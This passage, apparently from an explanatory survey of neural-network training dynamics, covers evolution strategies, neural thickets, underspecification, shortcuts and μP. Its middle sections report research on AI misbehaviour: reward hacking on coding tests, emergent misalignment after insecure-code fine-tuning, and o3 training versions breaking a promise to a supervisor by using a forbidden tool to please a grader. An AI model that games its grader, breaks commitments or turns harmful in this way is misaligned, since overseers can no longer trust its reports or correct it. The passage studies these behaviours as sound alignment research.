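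Some researchers doubt that the method can be reliable at this scale. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that random directions are nearly perpendicular to any useful one, so the search rarely finds a good direction and its sideways steps pile up. It proposes searching only among a few directions already known to be helpful. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) contains a theorem that the size of a random change's component along a useful direction does not depend on the number of parameters, $d$. Both papers are right, because the sideways part grows with $\sqrt{d}$ while the useful component does not. The question is again how much the sideways part hurts.

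Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated that for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30 offspring, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. They also found that partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, every offspring scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

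Suppose the parent scores 60% and four offspring score 50%, 48%, 46% and 44%. Moving this model's weights a long way in any direction lowers its accuracy. In billions of dimensions, random changes of the same kind have almost identical lengths, so all the offspring lose a similar amount of accuracy this way. Subtracting their mean score of 47% removes this shared loss and leaves differences of 3, 1, −1 and −3 points, which still separate better directions from worse ones. With the team's settings, averaging makes the parent's own step about 11 times shorter than an offspring's change. The accuracy lost to curvature falls with the square of the length, so it shrinks to less than a hundredth.

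Smaller changes did produce offspring that beat the parent, but training was slower. Accuracy on a fixed set of problems jumps up and down with tiny changes in the weights, and at small distances these jumps obscure the slope. Moving toward only the best of the 30 offspring, with the step scaled down, also worked less well than averaging them all. Using more than about 30 offspring made the steps shorter but barely increased the gain per step.

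The sideways movement does have measurable effects. Hoy's team trained its model on four tasks in sequence and found that evolution strategies had moved the weights 94 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had, within 4% of the distance of a pure random walk. Evolution strategies lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, though, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. A model with weights halfway between those of the two finished models worked about as well as either, so both lie in one connected region of good solutions.

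### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola removed the sequence of steps altogether. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, added random noise to all the weights and measured how many of 500 altered copies did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest, and on Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that improved by a given margin also rose with size. Most altered copies did better on one task and worse on others.

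They called this kind of neighbourhood a thicket and built a training method on it. The method makes 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and answers each new question by a vote among them. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The four trained versions used equal training compute. The third column shows the original model's accuracy when it answers each question many times and the final answer is chosen by vote.

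| Task | Original | Original with voting | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Random changes with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 58.6 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| Programming | 69.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Chemistry | 38.5 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |

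Random search is competitive on most of these tasks, though not on chemistry. But the comparison favours it, because it uses 50 answers per question while the models trained with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies use one. Those models scored higher when their answers were also combined by voting, and a single altered copy did much worse than 50 together. To reduce the computation per question, Gan and Isola trained one model on the group's answers. That model scored 84.3% on GSM8K, about halfway between the original and the full group.

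Part of the gain was also superficial. On GSM8K, the group gained 19.0 points from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mix. Thickets might also help explain why training on random scores improved one model's mathematics. If most small changes help a task, an update in a meaningless direction may help too.

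To find out what creates a thicket, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then gave it the start of a straight line. When the network had no earlier training, none of 1,000 random changes to it produced a good continuation. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some changes did. After training on lines alone, the network already continued them almost perfectly, and random changes did not improve it. Mixed training may also create the thickets around language models, but nobody has confirmed this.

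### Votes, biases and constant shifts

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and found that they don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others by adding the same random numbers to its logits at every step. On harder mathematics, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to all the weights raised it to 74.7%. In 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task that they tested under the original conditions, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

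An even simpler method, voting over ordinary samples from the same model, scored 92.1% on Countdown, slightly above the 91.7% from random weight changes. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with this model, so much of the advantage they saw came from a weak baseline. Picking the best voters still mattered for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too often wrong. Dufour's team does not rule out that useful specialists lie near the pretrained weights. Its language experiments also stop at 7 billion parameters, while the share of harmless or helpful changes was highest at 32 billion.

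The following month, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied a related question using ordinary fine-tuning in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained an adapter that adds a fixed list of numbers to the internal values at each layer, whatever the input. Over 18 models and 17 tasks it averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the unadapted models and 74.5% for LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that had over 200 times as many adjustable numbers in one of the models. Because the added numbers don't depend on the question, the frozen model must already have been able to do any computation that does. The exception was arbitrary rules that no text could have taught, such as a new letter cipher, which the adaptation itself had to store.

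On this account, a random change helps when it happens to push the model into a state that brings out an ability. Gröger's team measured how far they could scale or rotate each trained shift before the behaviour disappeared. Random search found no specialists in the quarter of cases where this range was narrowest, but found some in 17% of the cases where it was widest.

### Where the gradient is needed

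These small adaptations bring out abilities that came from pretraining. In a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, Gröger and colleagues found that adaptation worked for classifying text after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, but didn't help with scientific questions until after 105 billion. Gan and Isola's random search also scored near zero at every size when it started from untrained weights.

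Evolution strategies can still train small networks from scratch. Dailey's team trained an image classifier with 60,000 parameters this way, and in 2017 a group led by Xingwen Zhang came close to SGD's performance on a network with about three million, using very large numbers of offspring. No one has trained anything like a modern language model this way. The gradient has an enormous advantage in building such a model, but its advantage may be small in adapting a finished one to a narrow task, because only a few directions matter and many different steps along them will work.

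### The comparison with natural selection

People often compare gradient descent with natural selection, usually to argue about what AI training will produce. The comparison involves several claims, some more accurate than others.

Gradient descent and natural selection are both local processes. Selection can favour only variants that exist now, and most of them differ little from their parents. Neither process is guided by later benefits. A light-sensitive patch of skin spread because it was useful at the time, not because it might later become an eye, much as a network learns the first term of a staircase function because doing so lowers the loss. Both processes produce intricate structures that nobody planned. Evolution also includes sideways movement, since many genetic changes make no difference to survival and spread by chance. Hoy and colleagues note that the evolution of an influenza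 virus resembles a random walk in the same way that the movement of their model's weights does.

Backpropagation, however, gives each parameter its own correction on every batch, while natural selection acts on one overall result for all of an organism's genes, the number of its surviving offspring, which also depends on luck. In this respect selection is closer to an evolution strategy. Averaged over a large population, it does push inherited traits towards higher fitness, a link that the Price equation makes exact, but only as far as existing variation allows.

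Evolution and gradient descent also change different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to list them, so it specifies a body that learns. Genes don't pass on what an individual has learned, whereas gradient descent adjusts the connections directly and keeps every change. K2-Horizon's weights take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome, and its 450,000 training steps outnumber the roughly 250,000 generations since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

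These differences suggest another way to compare gradient descent with evolution. Gan and Isola mention the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s that selection can favour organisms able to learn useful behaviour quickly. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to evolution, because it produces a starting point with useful adaptations nearby, and fine-tuning corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Alternatively, the genome corresponds to the architecture and learning rule, and a single life to the whole of training.

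### What evolution implies for AI

The choice between these pairings is central to a dispute about what goals trained networks might have. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which they called mesa-optimizers. They used humans as an example. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet it produced people who pursue many other things and use contraception. Similarly, a trained network might achieve a low loss while pursuing a different goal.

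Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to give powerful AI systems preferences that are hard to foresee, with disastrous results. They compare this to human evolution. Selection for finding energy-rich food gave people a taste for sweetness, and people now make sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone.

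Quintin Pope rejected this use of evolution in two essays in 2023. He argued that selection shaped human values only indirectly, through a genome that built a brain with simple reward signals, and that the values themselves came from learning within each life. Since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, no reward signal could have taught them to value it. Training acts on the network itself, so he considered a person's learning a better comparison than evolution. Pope also disputed that AI abilities must leap ahead of their alignment because human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. He thought the human leap came when culture let people pass on what they had learned, which genes could not do, whereas training already preserves what a network learns.

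Pope is right about the mechanism, which weakens any prediction that relies on selection being slow and indirect. But Hubinger's argument requires only that a process shape a system based on its behaviour in some situations and that the system later face others. Contraception did not exist while selection was shaping human desires, so selection could not have adapted those desires to it. Gradient descent has the same limit because it corrects every parameter precisely, but only for the inputs it receives. Learning within a lifetime does not remove the problem, as people often grow up with values their parents and teachers did not intend.

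Evolution therefore makes it plausible that training could produce goals nobody chose. It is little evidence of how often this would happen, because humans are a single case, produced under conditions nobody designed. Developers can also add new situations to the training data and test a model before release, which natural selection could not do. How much this helps depends on whether they can think of the situations that matter.

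## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Many parameter settings can reach the same loss on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Researchers call this underdetermination, or underspecification. The earlier two-weight model is a small example, because its weights only had to add up to 2. In larger networks, details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples may determine which of these settings training reaches.

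In 2020 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. In the training data, a sentence made of the same words usually did follow, so a network could do well either by comparing words or by working out who visited whom, and both methods gave nearly the same loss.

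The same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, found similar differences in networks for images, medicine and language. Their networks for detecting eye disease did equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. Ordinary test data can't reveal such differences because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same coincidences.

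### Why training finds shortcuts

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities but used them for the wrong goal. In training, running to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often.

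The reward did not favor running right over seeking the coin, but gradient descent tends to pick up whatever signal is easiest to use. Suppose a linear model with two inputs must output 1. The first input is 1 and reliably indicates the answer, while the second is 3 and is related to the answer only by coincidence in the training data. The slope for each weight is proportional to its input, so gradient descent starting from zero weights ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and the second input supplies 0.9 of the output. If the coincidence reverses on new data and the second input becomes −3, the model outputs −0.8.

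Once a model has learned a shortcut that usually works, it learns better features more slowly. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and a shortcut gives the right one in 999 examples out of 1,000. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 50%, so every example pushes the right label's logit up with a strength of 0.5. After learning the shortcut, the model gives the right label a probability of 99% in the ordinary examples and 1% in the exception. The average push is then 0.011, about 45 times weaker, which leaves little gradient for learning a feature that would handle every case. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

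Medical networks have learned such shortcuts. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia could identify which hospital had taken an X-ray. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so recognizing the hospital improved the network's score but gave no information about the patient's lungs.

Language models find shortcuts too. A model trained with RL to write programs earns its reward when the tests pass, and it can sometimes make them pass without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. It happens because the checker rewards something its designers did not want, unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was right but the training levels were ambiguous.

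Current models differ considerably in how often they exploit loopholes. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested them on 25 scenarios that each contained a loophole. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at least 10% of the time. Developers can evidently suppress much of this behavior, but a low rate on 25 known loopholes is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it finds one that nobody has identified.

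### Traits that spread without a reward

RL can also change traits that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. A training step multiplies the probability of every output by some factor. If the outputs whose probability grows tend to have a certain trait, that trait becomes more common.

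Suppose a model answers mathematics questions, and some of its answers flatter the user. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right. One training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9.

| Kind of answer | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with flattery | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Right, without flattery | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
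| Wrong, with flattery | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Wrong, without flattery | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

The share of answers containing flattery rises from 40% to 42%, although training did not reward flattery. If the model had flattered equally often in its right and wrong answers, the share would have stayed at 40%. If training continues in the same way until every answer is right, the share reaches 60%, which was the share among the right answers at the start.

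To write this as a formula, let $s$ be an output's trait score (here 1 with flattery and 0 without) and $\omega$ the factor by which its probability changes. The average trait level before the step is $\mathbb{E}[s]$. Afterwards it is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, where both averages use the old probabilities. The probabilities add up to one before and after the step, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, and the change in the trait level is

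$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

In the example this is 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02. The covariance measures how much the trait and the growth in probability vary together across the model's outputs. Outputs with higher reward usually grow more in probability, but not always, because all outputs share the same parameters and an update that favors one can raise others as well. The full Price equation has a second term for traits whose score changes when the model does. This term is zero for a property of the text itself, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

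Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They made a trait more common among the good answers but did not include it in the reward. The trait spread during training, and when they made it more common among the bad answers, it declined.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost all of these hints. The others, including models trained without hints, were hardly influenced. The Price estimates, added up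 over the run, came within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change.

The simulated trait did not itself affect reward, but following hints did. A small model that struggles with arithmetic gets more reward by copying a hint that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. The experiment therefore shows both the accuracy of the equation and the spread of a shortcut.

In a third test, the team tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 updates on school word problems. Features that were associated with right answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker, mostly within the first five updates. The correlation between the estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

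This close match is expected, because the formula is an identity and any mismatch comes only from sampling error. Calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the step, so the equation can be used to attribute a change to its causes only after the change has happened. Soubki and colleagues point out that it does not predict future changes. Prediction would require knowing how the covariance will change as training continues.

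*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors will change during RL from how common each one is beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward. By the same reasoning, reward should rise fastest while attempts at the same problem still differ in their scores, and level off once they all score the same. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

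### When two behaviors earn the same reward

If two behaviors score equally well, training can still favor the more common one. The research group Geodesic shows this with a model that has only a few possible outputs. The policy gradient changes each output's logit in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. If two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more probable one therefore gets a larger increase, which widens its lead.

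Suppose a model completes a task by method A in 2% of attempts and by method B in 1%, and fails in the other 97%. If training follows the exact gradient until the model succeeds 99% of the time, the model will use method A in 97% of attempts and method B in only 2%. The ratio between the methods grows from two to one to about fifty to one, although both earn the same reward of 1. In real training, even when both methods start at the same frequency, luck in the first few samples can decide which one takes over.

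Geodesic also considers unequal rewards, where an honest approach solves 80% of the tasks and a hack always gets the reward. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model first learns the honest approach. But the hack earns slightly more, so it takes over with enough further training. In this toy model, a good starting point delays the hack's takeover but doesn't prevent it.

In the third case, Geodesic imagines a model with two internal patterns that complete the training tasks equally well, though one fails on a different kind of task. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two look identical throughout training, and only the new tasks reveal which pattern took over. Geodesic presents these calculations as aids to intuition and does not claim that large language models behave this way. But they show that reward alone need not determine what a model learns, even in a very simple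 setting.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked selected open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

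The examples fit two descriptions: "write insecure code" and "be a malicious assistant". Later work offers reasons why training tends towards the second:

- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature inside the model that is active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Pretraining had already taught the model to imitate such characters, so fine-tuning only had to bring one out.
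- Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models that gave bad advice on one subject with models that had become harmful in general. The general solution reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change. To get a model that misbehaved only on the one subject, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on others.
- Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward-hack in coding tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in those tasks greatly reduced the spread.

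These explanations are compatible. If a small shift along a direction already established in pretraining is enough to fit the examples, gradient descent will make that shift before it builds a new rule for one special case.

Good behavior can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described 15 desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and used a language model to generate difficult conversations about them in fields from medicine to engineering. They replaced 5% of an ordinary RL training mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

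The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, where the extra conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for reward hacking in code.

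The result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed both the training and many of the 53 evaluations. There is also little sign of a single general trait that training could strengthen, since the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11 across OpenAI's models. A high score could mean that a model has acquired good habits or that it has become better at working out what a grader wants.

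### Reward as a goal or a source of habits

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that people who expect RL to produce systems that want reward misunderstand what reward does. Reward only scales an update that strengthens whatever computation led to the output. A robot that earns a reward for picking up trash gets better at recognizing trash and moving towards it, but the update doesn't require it to have any concept of reward. On this view, strong RL produces a bundle of reinforced habits. The CoinRun agent is a good example, since it kept running to the right even when that no longer earned reward.

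The same update can also reinforce thinking about reward. If reasoning about what the grader will check raises a model's score, that reasoning becomes more common. Language models are pretrained on plenty of text about graders and training, so such reasoning can occur early enough for RL to strengthen it. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

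A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the models believed. They took unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles and reports. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only with a forbidden tool, which it had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

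| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. On 14 coding evaluations with harmless conflicts, such as a choice between two ways of writing a loop, the models also increasingly sided with the grader during training. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and changed less, so RL had not simply made the models more obedient to everyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a separate account of the work, describes a late version of the model that was asked for a random odd number. It answered 4 after stray data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even numbers.

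This is strong evidence that RL can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about its grader, but weaker evidence about released products, because these versions had no safety training and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on context. A model might follow its habits in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its RL training. Their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

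The growing variety of RL tasks is one reason to expect more reward-seeking. If a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 chances to be reinforced. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds, the trick gets about one chance, while a strategy that works on every kind, such as finding out what the grader rewards, can still be reinforced on all 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training lets reward-seeking become dominant from a rarer starting point, provided that it gives some advantage and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do.

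Reward-seeking is not the only strategy that works across tasks. Readers of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with reward, and that thinking about the grader may add little if the model still needs the specific skill. The toy model also assumes that learning a task without thinking about the grader does not help a model that does think about it, which *Physics of RL* acknowledges is unrealistic. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, expects a pattern of reasoning to spread according to how much it causes itself to be selected and how likely it was beforehand. Its *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward, and that they carry different risks.

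Most of these arguments are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for comparing and testing them by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL.

Turner's view can accommodate Højmark's results with one modification. Reward need not become a goal, but it can strengthen a habit of checking what the grader will reward. A model that does this only on tasks like those in training is still mostly a bundle of habits, but if the habit spreads to everything the model does, it will behave nearly the same as a model whose goal is reward.

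More varied training data would not necessarily show whether a model has learned the intended goals or different ones that earn the same reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in some levels was enough to show the difference, because an agent that ran to the end of the level missed its reward. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader earns the same score as a model with the intended goals on every training task, however many tasks the developers add, so there is no difference in score for the update to act on.

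## What it would take to explain a trained model

Someone who asks for an explanation of an AI system may want to know the rule that made it, predict measurable properties of its training, or understand the computation that the finished model performs. Developers already know the rule, because they wrote it. In principle, anyone with enough computers can also use it to predict everything else, by running it and observing the result. But a prediction is useful only if it takes less computation than the training run, and the run produces a long list of parameters that someone still has to interpret.

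*AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny networks from the AI safety research group ARC, illustrates the gap. The networks ARC studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and then pick out the position of the second-largest. ARC knows the training task, the loss and every weight.

The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and gets about one in 13,000 inputs wrong. ARC derived this error rate from the weights alone. The network in effect multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results, and where mistakes can occur, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC also used the analysis to write a similar network by hand that is never wrong.

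The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Two of its 16 hidden units together track the largest number so far. One holds the previous maximum, and the other holds how much the newest number exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. For the inputs 1, 3 and 2, the pair holds 0 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 0. The sums are 1, 3 and 3, the largest number at each step. ARC found similar roles for three more units, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis.

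ARC's strict standard is that an explanation should let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as testing it on random inputs would, for the same amount of computation. A looser explanation could still be useful, such as for finding a fault. But a language model has a billion times as many parameters as this network, and its task is far harder to define.

Researchers can also predict training without understanding the finished computation, or the reverse. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss without identifying any circuit inside it. Nanda's team worked out how a network adds numbers by rotating angles, but did not derive why training favors rotations.

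### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers, argued in April 2026 that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and they named it learning mechanics. In mechanics, forces move objects through space, and in training, gradients move a network through the space of possible parameters. The theory would mostly describe coarse quantities such as the loss, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. The group offers five kinds of evidence:

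- Some simplified networks have exact solutions, such as the deep linear networks that learn strong patterns first.
- Networks become simpler to describe as they approach infinite size, where training is either lazy or rich.
- Some aggregate quantities obey simple laws, such as scaling laws and the limit on sharpness.
- Researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size in plain SGD, for example, and taking half as many steps, leaves the path of training almost unchanged.
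- Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

This evidence is uneven. The exact solutions are mostly for networks that nobody uses in practice, and researchers found the scaling laws by measurement and still can't derive their exponents. The group acknowledges that how similar two models look inside depends heavily on how one compares them. Much of the work on large networks rests on what the group calls the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Nobody has proved this hypothesis, and a benefit that comes only from finite size would refute it.

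*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the same field as less unified, a group of partly overlapping research programs, each with its own assumptions. For instance, a theorem about lazy training may explain why training converges but not how a network learns features.

Simon's group wants a theory that starts from the training procedure and makes numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, and state where it fails. The group lists ten open directions. Researchers still need solvable models of deep nonlinear learning, a theory of natural data, a precise definition of a feature, and a way to predict scaling exponents before training. They don't know what makes an optimizer good, why sharpness rises, or whether training minimizes some definite kind of complexity.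 The group also asks whether infinite networks are the right reference point, whether theory could eliminate hyperparameters, and in what sense separately trained models are alike. It expects a theory to settle these questions within a decade.

### Settings for a model too expensive to tune

The theory's best practical result so far concerns the learning rate. Developers can't try dozens of rates on a model that takes months to train, so they want to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. This often fails with the usual setup. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained image networks with layers of 256 to 8,192 units, and the best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten across that range.

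In a network with one hidden layer, each of the $n$ hidden units multiplies the input by an input weight and then by an output weight, and the network adds up the results. The usual random start gives the input weights a typical size of 1 and the output weights a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the input is 1, the output is 1 too low, and the loss is half the squared error, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta$ times each unit's input weight to its output weight. All of these changes push the output up, by about $\eta n$ in total.

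| Network | Rise in output after one step | Typical change in an input weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, learning rate 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 units, same learning rate | 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 units, learning rate divided by 100 | 1.00 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 units, μP | 1.01 | 0.1% |

With the old learning rate, the wide network overshoots a hundredfold. Dividing the rate by 100 corrects the output, but the input weights, which determine what the hidden units respond to, then hardly move, and training becomes lazy. In this example, maximal update parametrization, or μP, makes the starting output weights ten times smaller than usual, lowers their learning rate to 0.0001 and raises the rate for the input weights to 1. The wide network then takes the same kind of step as the narrow one, so the best base learning rate should be about the same for both.

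Yang's team tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 350 million. The larger model beat the published results for BERT-large, Google's language model of that size, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. The team then applied settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. Settings for safeguards against overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer. For transfer across depth, batch size and training time, the team had experiments but no theory.

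In an interview with Imbue, the AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon said that μP saw heavy use around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling up. *Summer-22B* (2026), a report on building a video model with μP, describes settings that carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters and from 1,000 to 100,000 training steps with minimal adjustment. Other methods exist. The K2 Team, for example, measured how the best learning rate changed across its own small models and extended the pattern to larger ones.

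The recipe needs a new derivation whenever the architecture changes. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived it in *GQA-μP* for a common design in which attention heads share some parameters. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared two versions of the recipe for networks trained with Muon and AdamW together, and only one kept the best learning rate stable as the networks got deeper. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the transfer works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay.

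It is also unclear why the method works so well. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) has a proof for linear networks but only experiments for nonlinear networks and for Adam. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) switched parts of μP on and off in models trained with AdamW. Nearly all the benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, the table of numbers that represents tokens. The theory correctly calls for that increase, but most of its other corrections seem to matter little with AdamW.

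μP is a real success for predicting training, because it gives a useful number before an expensive run. It doesn't predict what the finished model will be able to do or how it will behave.

### Objections to a theory

Some researchers think trained models are too complicated, or training too random, for a useful theory. Simon's group replies that theories of small parts, such as μP, already help. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and still make good predictions.

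These replies are convincing for averages over many parameters and inputs, but less so for one behavior on one rare input, where the average may not be very informative. A theory of gases can predict the pressure in a room without predicting where a particular molecule will be. Some of the most important questions about an AI system are about specific behaviors on specific inputs.

The objection about data is harder to answer. If a model's abilities mostly reflect the structure of its training text, a theory of training can't predict them without a theory of text. Simon's group agrees that the field needs both, and suggests that models may often learn from a small set of statistics in the data. This may hold for skills that depend on simple statistics such as word frequencies. But nobody can count how often text requires a given skill, and that frequency determines when the skill appears.

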